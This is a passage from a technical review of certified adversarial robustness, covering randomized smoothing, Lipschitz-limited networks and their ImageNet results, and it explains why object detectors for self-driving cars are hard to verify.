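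The comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to keep the certified share stable, while many of the eleven papers train for robustness. Le and Cao also chose budgets at which the certified share was falling steeply. On MNIST, the average share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference between two networks could produce a large difference in the count. Results from certified training may well vary less, but this experiment did not test that.

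Because each certificate applies to a specific network, a manufacturer could train many networks with different seeds and keep the one with the most certificates, but this may bring little benefit on the new images that a car's camera constantly records. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images.

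## How far do randomized smoothing and Lipschitz limits extend the guarantees?

Bound propagation takes a lot of computation because it follows every allowed alteration through the network. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-limited networks avoid most of that work. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the vote. Lipschitz-limited networks are built from layers that cannot magnify a change, so a guarantee takes only one ordinary pass. Researchers have used these methods to certify ImageNet classifiers with hundreds of millions and even billions of weights, but only against very small alterations.

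### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often to copies of the image with random Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ is the same for every pixel value. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for this idea. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the one that later versions rely on. Nobody can calculate the exact vote of a neural network over all possible noise, so their procedure takes samples:

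1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies and picks the most common label.
2. It runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count it calculates a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote, which holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, it certifies the label within an ℓ2 radius of R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a normally distributed number has probability p of lying less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and f labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound p is then about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and R is 1.16.

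The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that label at least a share p of the noisy copies "cat". The classifier that loses the most "cat" votes when an attacker shifts the image has a flat class boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and "cat" keeps its majority until the shifted image reaches it. In the example, a shift of length 0.5 still leaves "cat" with at least 91% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone, because for any longer shift, some classifier with the same vote would change its label.

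The theorem makes no assumptions about f, and the procedure needs only the labels that f returns. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of layers and any kind of nonlinear function, whether or not the attacker knows the gradients. This lets smoothing certify networks far too large for bound propagation.

However, f has to classify very noisy images. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Ordinary classifiers, trained without such noise, often mislabel these images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

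### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier, took 110 seconds. A camera at 30 frames a second records 3,300 frames in that time. The noisy copies of the photograph are independent, so an operator can spread them over many processors, but the total computation stays the same.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, n copies show only that the true share is probably at least 0.001^(1/n), at 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, the largest radius the procedure can certify is therefore:

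| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Stronger noise raises these limits in proportion but makes the copies harder to classify, so a designer must choose between high accuracy at small radii and lower accuracy at larger ones.

Labelling an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. The procedure abstained on 12% of the images because so few copies could not settle a close vote. An attacker can exploit this by making the vote closer. The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which counts every possible copy, and an alteration slightly shorter than R may leave that classifier's top two labels almost tied without changing its label. The sampled vote will then usually abstain, and a car would have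 to reject another frame.

Two proposals reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network in advance to predict the result of the vote, so one run replaces thousands. It uses conformal calibration, a statistical correction based on held-out examples, to keep the predicted vote share conservative. Such corrections normally control the average error rate over images similar to the held-out ones. This is weaker than a guarantee for each image, and attacked images may not be similar. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network near the image with a linear function and uses that to calculate the effect of the noise. It reports certification almost ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it depends on an approximation that the original theorem does not need.

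### Small changes to every pixel

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 allows only a very small change to each value if an attacker spreads the change over the whole image. Changing each of d values by the same amount gives a total ℓ2 length of √d times that amount, so a certificate of radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so a radius of 1.16 gives a budget of 0.0030, or 0.76/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. An attacker who moves every value by one step produces a change of length 1.52, which is outside the certified radius.

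On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius protects against changes of up to about 5.3/255 per value. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 on the larger image would take a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. A sharper proof cannot remove this limit for Gaussian noise, because the alterations that the vote rules out form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

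Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can take four times the σ and get four times the radius. But √d is also four times larger, so the guaranteed change per value stays the same, and higher resolution at best does no harm to the ℓ∞ guarantee. In practice, researchers mostly use the same three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, probably because telling a thousand classes apart requires fine detail. The guarantee per value is therefore much weaker on ImageNet.

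### ImageNet results since 2019

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its clean accuracy. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together serve as f. But their denoiser was not good enough, and classifiers trained directly on noise, such as those of Horváth and colleagues in 2022, did better.

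Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model. They used a public diffusion model with 552 million weights and a public classifier with 305 million, without training either further. The method adds noise to the image, finds the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, removes the noise in a single pass and classifies the result. A single pass gave better accuracy than the usual sequence of small steps, each of which adds fresh noise and may destroy information about the image. Purification defences use almost the same components, but the only evidence for their robustness is that attacks have failed, whereas this method proves robustness by counting votes over thousands of noisy copies.

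*DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a majority vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that going from one vote to five lowers clean accuracy but raises certified accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in the denoiser's noise estimate. These errors make the cleaned image differ from the original by σ times the error, and the classifier has not been trained on such images. The method takes a gradient step to find noise that makes the classifier do worse after denoising, then trains the classifier on the denoised images, much as adversarial training does with altered images.

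The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each figure is for the noise level that suits its radius, so a single classifier rarely achieves all the figures in a row.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | – |
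| Training on noise, Horváth and colleagues, 2022 | 57.0% (65.6%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 21.2% (38.6%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Repeated denoising, *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8% (84.0%) | 67.0% (80.2%) | 25.8% (67.8%) |
| Training on denoising errors, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and clean accuracy also rose. Much of the gain comes from better diffusion models and classifiers that other researchers built for other purposes. However, ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 1 and 3 correspond to ℓ∞ budgets of only 0.33/255, 0.66/255 and 1.97/255 when spread evenly over every value of a 224 × 224 colour image.

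Progress since 2022 is harder to judge. *DensePure* had already reported higher figures at radii 0.5 and 1.0 than the results Hedayatnia and colleagues call state of the art. Hedayatnia and colleagues also certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Results from different tests are not directly comparable. The method of Carlini and colleagues scored 71.1% at radius 0.5 in their own test, 74.0% in the *DensePure* test and 62% in the 2025 test, which used a smaller classifier. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In such comparisons, repeated denoising added 3.8 points at radius 0.5 and 7.2 at radius 1.0, and training on denoising errors added 6 and 5 points at the same radii over ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images.

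### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant K is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin between two classes has the constant K, an alteration of length r lowers it by at most K · r. The label is therefore safe within

R = margin / K.

Smoothing is a special case of this rule. If p is the vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p). A Lipschitz-limited network gets its constant from the design of its layers, so it needs no noisy votes. One forward pass gives both the label and a certificate that holds with certainty rather than at a chosen confidence level.

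Suppose a network's logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1. One logit can fall while another rises, so the difference between them can change by up to √2 per unit of change in the input. If the logits are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog", the margin is 0.8 and the label cannot change to "dog" within a radius of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The certified radius for the image is the smallest such radius over all the wrong classes.

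Finding a small K for a deep network is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 340, and even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.03. The network may be far less sensitive than the bound suggests, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most.

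Designers therefore try to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Layers that shrink changes would also satisfy this limit, but would shrink the differences between classes too. Orthogonal matrices, like rotations, preserve the length of every vector, so they neither amplify nor shrink changes. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is hard because an ordinary gradient step makes them slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier methods rebuilt the matrices from other variables at every step, which took a lot of computation, and most networks had no more than 32 million weights.

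### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, describe a network of this kind with up to two billion weights. They made four main changes to the usual design:

- Training updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which is expensive to compute, but for small steps the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. At the end of each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated errors.
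- Shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution whose filter wraps around the image edges preserves all distances only if the filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just moves the image, perhaps with its sign reversed. The network therefore moves a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.
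- The nonlinear function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It can't increase the distance between two inputs.
- The last stage combines all positions in a channel by taking their ℓ2 length, which also has a constant of 1.

The shifts let the network compare neighbouring parts of an image. Without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The design leaves out attention, the main component of transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

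On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million weights and extra synthetic training images has 92.7% clean accuracy, 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and 55.8% at 108/255. The larger radius covers changes of up to about 1.95/255 in every value at once. The small CNN-7 network of the last section had 66.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, so the larger network does worse against that threat. However, the larger network's ℓ2 certificate also covers concentrated changes, such as 108 brightness steps in a single value, which CNN-7's ℓ∞ certificate does not.

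Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for two radii:

| Network | Weights | Radius 36/255: certified (clean) | Radius 1: certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 35.0% (45.6%) | 14.2% (18.8%) |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 40.7% (52.3%) | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.3% (55.9%) | 21.1% (40.2%) |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

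LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1 is eight points higher than LiResNet's, and clean accuracy has more than doubled. At 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point. BRONet has less than a twentieth as many weights, but it was also trained on synthetic images. Le and Cao list the eight-point gain among results without confidence intervals, but their measurements on small networks don't show how much LipNeXt's results would change in a second run.

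Larger networks seem to achieve higher certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers made no real difference.

Smoothing is still much more accurate at the same radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 in 2019, and *DensePure* later reached 67%. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of passes per image, and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for critical uses. The first objection is serious, but the second is weaker because the risk can be reduced with little loss of radius. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, lowering the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. On video at 30 frames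 a second, the permitted number of false certificates would fall from 108 an hour to about one every nine hours.

LipNeXt's certificates also need a margin for rounding error. Hu and colleagues train the network in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. A certificate very close to the limit may therefore be wrong, as with other verifiers.

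### Larger networks and the same small radii

Guarantees are no longer limited to small networks. The diffusion denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues have 857 million weights in total, and LipNeXt has two billion. But nobody has certified an ordinary large network at a useful budget by calculating bounds through its layers. Smoothing does not calculate these bounds, and LipNeXt needs a network designed for certification from the start.

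The allowed changes have not grown with the networks. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an attacker uses up a budget of 36/255 by changing 1,296 of the 150,528 values (less than 1%) by one brightness step each. At radius 1, the attacker can change about 65,000 values by one step, or 100 values by 25 steps. People would not notice most of these changes, or many larger ones. Readers therefore learn little from a figure such as "71% certified accuracy on ImageNet" without the radius.

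This work has also stayed with image classification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) notes that Carlini and colleagues tested diffusion denoising only on classification, and examines other vision tasks. An object detector may return a different number of boxes for each noisy copy of an image, so there is no single label to vote on. Researchers have adapted both randomized smoothing and Lipschitz limits to object detection. For example, smoothing can use the medians of box coordinates instead of votes, and LipSSD limits the Lipschitz constants of the detector's layers.

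### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate gives a distance to the nearest image with a different label, and the current label may already be wrong. If an attacker has altered an image so that a pedestrian is classified as "road", the altered image can still have a certificate for "road". Their extreme example is a random classifier that has learned nothing and returns the same class 75% of the time for every input. Smoothing would still certify every image at a radius of 0.67σ.

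Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees the certified radius can skip the area inside it and take larger steps when searching for adversarial examples. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. A certificate in one norm may offer little protection in another, and rotating or shifting an image can produce a large ℓp change that looks harmless. Buyers who hear "guarantee" may neglect other precautions, which Cullen and colleagues call "security theater". They want researchers to compare the time, memory and parallel computing that each method needs, since the verification competition compares only tools that calculate bounds.

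The best reply to the main point is that a certificate for an altered image also covers the original if the original lies within its radius. Suppose attackers have a budget of 0.5, the furthest they can move an image, and the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.6. If someone altered that image, the original is within 0.5 of it, so both have the same label. The system can't detect whether an attack took place, but the certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget changed the label. An adversarial example can be certified only if the attacker moved the image further than the certificate's radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the budget.

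The other technical objections are also weaker than they appear. The random classifier would have very low certified accuracy, since most of its labels would be wrong. An attacker who knows the radius may search faster but still won't find an adversarial example inside it. A defence that depends on hiding its certificates would also break the usual rule against relying on secrecy. Later attacks have defeated many other defences, but a new attack can't overturn a valid certificate within its budget. A software bug, a rounding error or an unlucky sample can still make a certificate invalid.

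This reply depends on knowing the attacker's budget, which nobody knows for a camera on a public road. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image and shifts every value beneath it by half the brightness range produces a change of length 43. The largest radius in the smoothing results above is 3.0, where certified accuracy is below 30%. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that such a certificate, though valid, does not make a camera system secure.

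## Why is an object detector harder to certify than a classifier?

A car's object detector processes larger images than most certified classifiers do, and it returns a list of boxes instead of a single label. A verifier therefore has to follow more calculations and prove a more complicated statement about the output. Faster computers would help with the calculations, but researchers would still have to decide what the verifier should prove when a scene contains several objects. They have mostly avoided this question by certifying scenes with only one object.

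### Image size and network size

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) ran a verifier on simple networks that find one digit, traffic sign or runway. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) used small versions of two established detectors, SSD and YOLOv3.

The table compares these networks with open models. YOLOv8 is a general-purpose object detector for single images. BEVFormer and BEVFusion, both from 2022, are driving models that combine six camera views into one bird's-eye-view map of the road. BEVFormer uses only cameras, and BEVFusion adds lidar.

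| Object detector | Image size | Input values | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used in verification research** | | | |
| Digit finder | 90 × 90, grey | 8,100 | 2.0 million |
| Traffic-sign finder | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 2.0 million |
| Runway finder | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 16.9 million |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 8.7 million |
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 11.3 million |
| **Open models** | | | |
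| YOLOv8, smallest to largest | 640 × 640 | 1,228,800 | about 3 to 68 million |
| BEVFusion | six of 704 × 256, plus lidar | 3,244,032, plus lidar | tens of millions |
| BEVFormer | six of 1600 × 900 | 25,920,000 | about 69 million |

Carmakers mostly do not disclose the networks in their production cars, so open models are the best available comparison. Newer ones may be larger.

The gap is much wider in input size than in weights. BEVFormer has about six times as many weights as the SSD but more than 500 times as many input values, and the smallest YOLOv8 has fewer weights than the YOLOv3-tiny. The real gap is even wider because Brückner and colleagues tested changes in brightness, contrast and motion blur, each controlled by a single number. This gives an attacker far less freedom than changing all 49,152 input values independently.

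*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with a 640 × 640 image. A rough calculation shows how it could need that much. Linear bounds like those of CROWN express each neuron's limits as a weighted sum of the input values. With 1,228,800 inputs, each sum takes 4.9 MB in 32-bit numbers, so a million neurons take about 4,900 GB. Processing the neurons in batches can save memory but takes longer. Plain intervals need only two numbers per neuron but are much looser.

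Shrinking the camera image would make distant objects too small to find. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall in an image 1,600 pixels wide would be about 3 pixels tall if the image were shrunk to 128 pixels wide. Brückner and colleagues had to crop their 64 × 64 images so that every runway measured at least 10 pixels.

### From one label to a list of boxes

To certify a CIFAR-10 classifier on one image, a verifier must prove nine inequalities, one for each wrong class. An object detector has many more outputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a simplified YOLOv2 from the 2025 verification competition that takes a 52 × 52 image and divides it into a 13 × 13 grid. For each cell, it returns 125 numbers that describe five candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, a confidence score and scores for 20 classes. The network therefore outputs 845 candidate boxes for every image, even if the image contains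 no objects.

To rule out invented objects, a verifier must show that every candidate box away from a true object stays below the confidence threshold. This takes up to 845 inequalities for the small YOLOv2 and up to 8,400 for a YOLOv8 with a 640 × 640 image. The competition requires less, because its properties concern the raw outputs for particular candidate boxes, before NMS.

Proving that a real object stays visible is harder, because an attacker can make NMS discard the right box without moving it. Suppose the true box measures 100 × 100 pixels and the network proposes two candidates of the same size:

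- Candidate A lies 10 pixels to the right of the true box. Its IoU with the true box is 0.82 and its score is 0.80.
- Candidate B lies 40 pixels to the right. Its IoU with the true box is 0.43 and its score is 0.70.

The two candidate boxes have an IoU of 0.54 with each other, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 keeps A and discards B. If an alteration lowers A's score to 0.74 and raises B's to 0.76, NMS keeps B instead. B's overlap with the true box is below 0.5, so the object counts as missed, even though neither box has moved and both scores are still well above a confidence threshold of 0.5.

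Comparing two candidates' scores is harder for a verifier because it works with ranges of scores. If it can only show that A's score lies between 0.72 and 0.88 and B's between 0.60 and 0.76, it can't rule out that B wins, even if no real alteration would make B win. With 8,400 candidates there are about 35 million pairs, although only overlapping pairs of the same class matter.

Liu and colleagues give a condition sufficient to prove that an object stays visible. One candidate must have the right class, a sufficient score and a sufficient IoU with the true box under every alteration. Any box that could outrank this candidate and cause NMS to discard it must also be well placed. If both parts hold, some correct box always survives. The condition is stricter than necessary, because different candidates might keep the object visible under different alterations, even if no single candidate is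 good enough under all of them.

### Four properties to prove

An attacker can hide an object, misplace it, give it the wrong class or invent one. Let gᵢ be the box of true object i and cᵢ its class, and let dⱼ and kⱼ be the box and class of report j after NMS. To certify an image, a verifier must prove the relevant statement for every allowed alteration:

| Failure | Statement that rules it out |
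|---|---|
| Hiding | For every object i, some report j has IoU(gᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ 0.1 |
| Misplacing | For every object i, some report j has IoU(gᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ 0.5 |
| Mislabelling | For every object i, some report j has IoU(gᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ 0.5 and kⱼ = cᵢ |
| Inventing | For every report j, some object i has IoU(gᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ 0.5 and kⱼ = cᵢ |

A proof that an attack cannot mislabel an object also covers attacks that misplace its box or hide it. Elboher and colleagues use a single IoU threshold, so a badly placed box counts as a missed object. The lower threshold of 0.1 in the table distinguishes a badly placed box from a missed object, which matters for driving because a car can still brake for a pedestrian whose box is somewhat off.

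These statements are not strict enough for crowded scenes. Suppose two pedestrians each have a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with one box 10 pixels to the right of the other, so that their IoU is 0.6. If the detector reports the first pedestrian's box correctly but misses the second pedestrian, the one reported box matches both true boxes, and all four statements still hold.

Counting the detector's reports helps only partly. Brückner and colleagues' general definition requires as many reports as true objects, and a matching report for each object. In a scene with two pedestrians, one box that matches both, plus a false box across the street, would satisfy it. A safer property would pair each object with its own report, as the mAP score does, but then the verifier must account for every possible pairing.

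Neither team had to solve this problem, because both verified scenes with one object. The networks of Elboher and colleagues always return exactly one box, so they can't report a second object, and a box in the wrong place both misses the real object and reports a false one. Brückner and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring box. They argue that this loses no generality, but acknowledge in their proof that it can turn a wrong output into a right one. If the full system reports the real runway and a false one with a lower score, the simplified system reports only the real one. A certificate for the simplified system therefore doesn't rule out false detections by the full system.

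### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

All four properties depend on IoU. If G is the area of the true box, P the area of the predicted box and I the area they share, then

IoU = I / (G + P − I).

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification for Object Detection* why intersection over union (IoU) is hard to bound. It depends on four box coordinates at once and is neither convex nor concave. It is also not piecewise linear, so the methods that work for ReLU networks don't apply directly.

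Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 tall, and a verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box stays within 5 pixels of the true edge. In the worst case, the predicted box is 5 pixels too small on every side, so it measures 90 × 40 pixels. It lies inside the true box, so the IoU is 3,600/5,000, or 0.72, well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term of the formula separately. The shared area is at least 3,600, and the predicted area is at most 110 × 60, or 6,600. The largest possible union therefore appears to be 5,000 + 6,600 − 3,600, or 8,000, which gives a lower bound on the IoU of 3,600/8,000, or 0.45. This bound is too low because it combines the overlap of the smallest predicted box with the area of the largest one. As a result, the proof fails at a threshold of 0.5, even though no allowed box comes close to violating it.

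Most verifiers do not support division, so Elboher and colleagues instead test whether I − 0.5 × (G + P − I) is positive. This makes the property easier to encode but does not remove the slack. With the same separate bounds, the result is 3,600 − 4,000 = −400, so the proof still fails.

Tighter answers come from keeping related quantities together:

| How the verifier bounds the overlap | Lowest IoU |
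|---|---|
| Every area separately | 3,600/8,000 = 0.45 |
| Exact limits on the intersection and on the union, combined separately | 3,600/6,600 = 0.55 |
| All four edges together | 3,600/5,000 = 0.72 |
| Centre and size together | 4,275/5,141 = 0.83 |

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues obtain the third result. They show that the IoU rises as an edge moves towards the true edge, so the IoU is lowest when each edge is at one end of its range. A box has four edges, so there are only 16 combinations to check. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) gives closed formulas for the lowest IoU, with separate cases for a predicted box that is larger or smaller than the true one in each direction.

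The last row reflects the fact that most object detectors predict a box's centre, width and height, and the program calculates the edges from these. Suppose the centre can move by 3 pixels in each direction, and the width and height can each change by 4. Every edge can still move by 5 pixels, but the left and right edges can't both move inwards by 5, because that would shrink the width by 10. The worst allowed box is 96 × 46 pixels and is off centre by 3 pixels horizontally and vertically. Brückner and colleagues use this kind of dependence to calculate exact limits on the IoU from the network's raw outputs.

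Even exact geometry can't make up for loose bounds on those outputs. YOLOv2 starts from an anchor, a fixed reference box, and multiplies its width by eᵒ, where o is an output of the network. If bound propagation shows only that o is within 0.7 of the correct value, the predicted width may be anywhere from about half to twice the correct width. The lowest possible IoU is then just under 0.5, even if the centre and height are perfect.

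The same pixel error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a distant pedestrian's box is 10 pixels wide and 25 tall, and each edge can move by 2 pixels, the worst-case IoU is 0.504. At 3 pixels it is 0.30. A detector could therefore have certificates for nearby cars and none for people further away.

### Certifying a whole scene

A street scene may contain 20 or more objects. If a verifier certifies each object with probability 0.9, and the results are independent, it certifies all 20 in about 12% of scenes (0.9²⁰). To certify 90% of such scenes, it would have to certify 99.5% of the objects.

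The independence assumption is probably false, since the objects share an image and a network. The verifier would certify 90% of scenes if the failures all fell in the same few scenes, but none if every scene contained two objects that it could not certify. Per-object results alone can't determine the share of scenes certified, so researchers would have to measure it on real traffic scenes.

Combining certificates does not itself weaken them. If no allowed alteration hides the first pedestrian and none hides the second, then none hides either of them. For sampling methods, the combined chance of error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so 20 certificates that each hold with 99.9% confidence all hold with at least 98% confidence.

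Judging outputs jointly can help where the tolerance applies to several of them at once. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) does this for keypoint detection, in which a network marks particular points on an object such as an aircraft. Its method certified more images than an earlier one. But when the small objects perturbing the image could overlap the aircraft, the share of images certified fell quickly as the number of these objects rose from one to four.

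A self-driving car may not need a certificate for every object in view. A pedestrian ahead matters more than a parked car on a side street, so a manufacturer could require proofs only for objects near the planned path. But someone would then have to define which objects to include. False detections also need separate treatment, because a detector can report a pedestrian on an empty stretch of road, where there is no real object to certify.

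### Attention, pooling and box prediction

Newer object detectors contain operations that are difficult to bound, such as attention. Attention calculates a weighted average of features from different parts of the image, using weights that also depend on the image. Suppose two features both have the value 10 and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights add up to 1, so the average is exactly 10. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range of 8 to 12. A network with many attention layers repeats this kind of error many times. BEVFormer is even harder to bound because it also calculates which positions in the camera images to read.

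α,β-CROWN can process transformers, but its bounds may be too loose to prove much. Ladner and colleagues report that it left more than a third of the cases undecided on very small transformers, which have about a thousandth of BEVFormer's weights.

Lipschitz limits are similarly hard to apply to object detectors. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) excluded transformers from *LipSSD* because limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention is still an open problem. They also found parts of recent YOLO networks harder to control than SSD, the older design they chose. Even SSD has a problematic layer, which takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 window. The windows overlap, so one input value can affect nine outputs, and the layer can triple the ℓ2 length of a change. Lébé and colleagues did not limit the part that predicts the boxes, and their object detector has no certificates.

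Many object detectors also make predictions at several scales, with fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. LipSSD uses six scales. The same car may be a candidate at two scales, so a verifier has to compare scores from different branches of the network. If it bounds each branch separately, the bounds can fail to reflect that an alteration that lowers one score also lowers the other.

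Brückner and colleagues name attention and anchor-free boxes as the components of newer YOLO versions that remain highly challenging to certify. An anchor-free box need not be hard to certify in itself, since the network can output the distance from a point to each edge. But some versions, including YOLOv8, calculate each distance as an average of many possible distances, weighted by a softmax function. Attention weights also come from a softmax, so certifying these boxes involves the same problem in addition to the box geometry.

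Some of these components have substitutes. Average pooling, for example, is linear and so needs no approximation, unlike max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window. Brückner and colleagues trained YOLOv3-tiny with each type of pooling on 64 × 64 runway images. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, their verifier proved all 50 test cases with average pooling, in 20 seconds on average. With max pooling it proved 41, ran out of time on nine, and took 970 seconds on average. Switching to average pooling lowered mAP, averaged over several IoU requirements, by less than one percentage point. A manufacturer could accept that loss, but it would have to retrain the network, and the proof would cover only the new version.

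### What more computing could solve

More computing power would help most with memory and time. The 5,000 GB that Liu and colleagues estimate would fit on about 63 data-centre processors with 80 GB each, which is expensive but possible. However, that covers only one pass of bound propagation. If the bounds are loose, branch-and-bound may have to repeat the pass for exponentially many cases, more than extra processors can handle. Tighter bounds and networks designed for verification are likely to help more, as the pooling experiment suggests.

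Improved mathematical methods can now deal with the IoU calculation once the range of each coordinate is known. Liu and colleagues have also shown how to write NMS as an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle, but they estimate the network's output ranges by sampling, so their guarantee is probabilistic.

Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power, because they concern what to prove. Every property in the table above refers to the true boxes, which exist only for images that people have labelled. A classifier's certificate doesn't need the true label, since it guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same. For a camera on the road, the nearest equivalent is a guarantee that the boxes stay close to those the detector reports for the unaltered image. This is weaker, because the reported boxes may themselves be inaccurate. In the NMS example, candidate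 B has an IoU of 0.54 with candidate A, the box reported before the attack, but only 0.43 with the true box.

The choice of threshold is also a matter of judgement. A box with the right width but only half the right height has an IoU of 0.5 with the true box and passes the usual threshold. If the car estimates distance from the height of a pedestrian's box, it will place that pedestrian at twice the true distance.

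Driving models also output more than 2D boxes. In *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026), each detection consists of 11 numbers: three for position, three for size, two for velocity, and one each for heading, class and score. A proof about IoU alone would hold even if the detector put a cyclist in the right place but got its speed wrong, so engineers also have to choose limits on velocity error and include them in the property.

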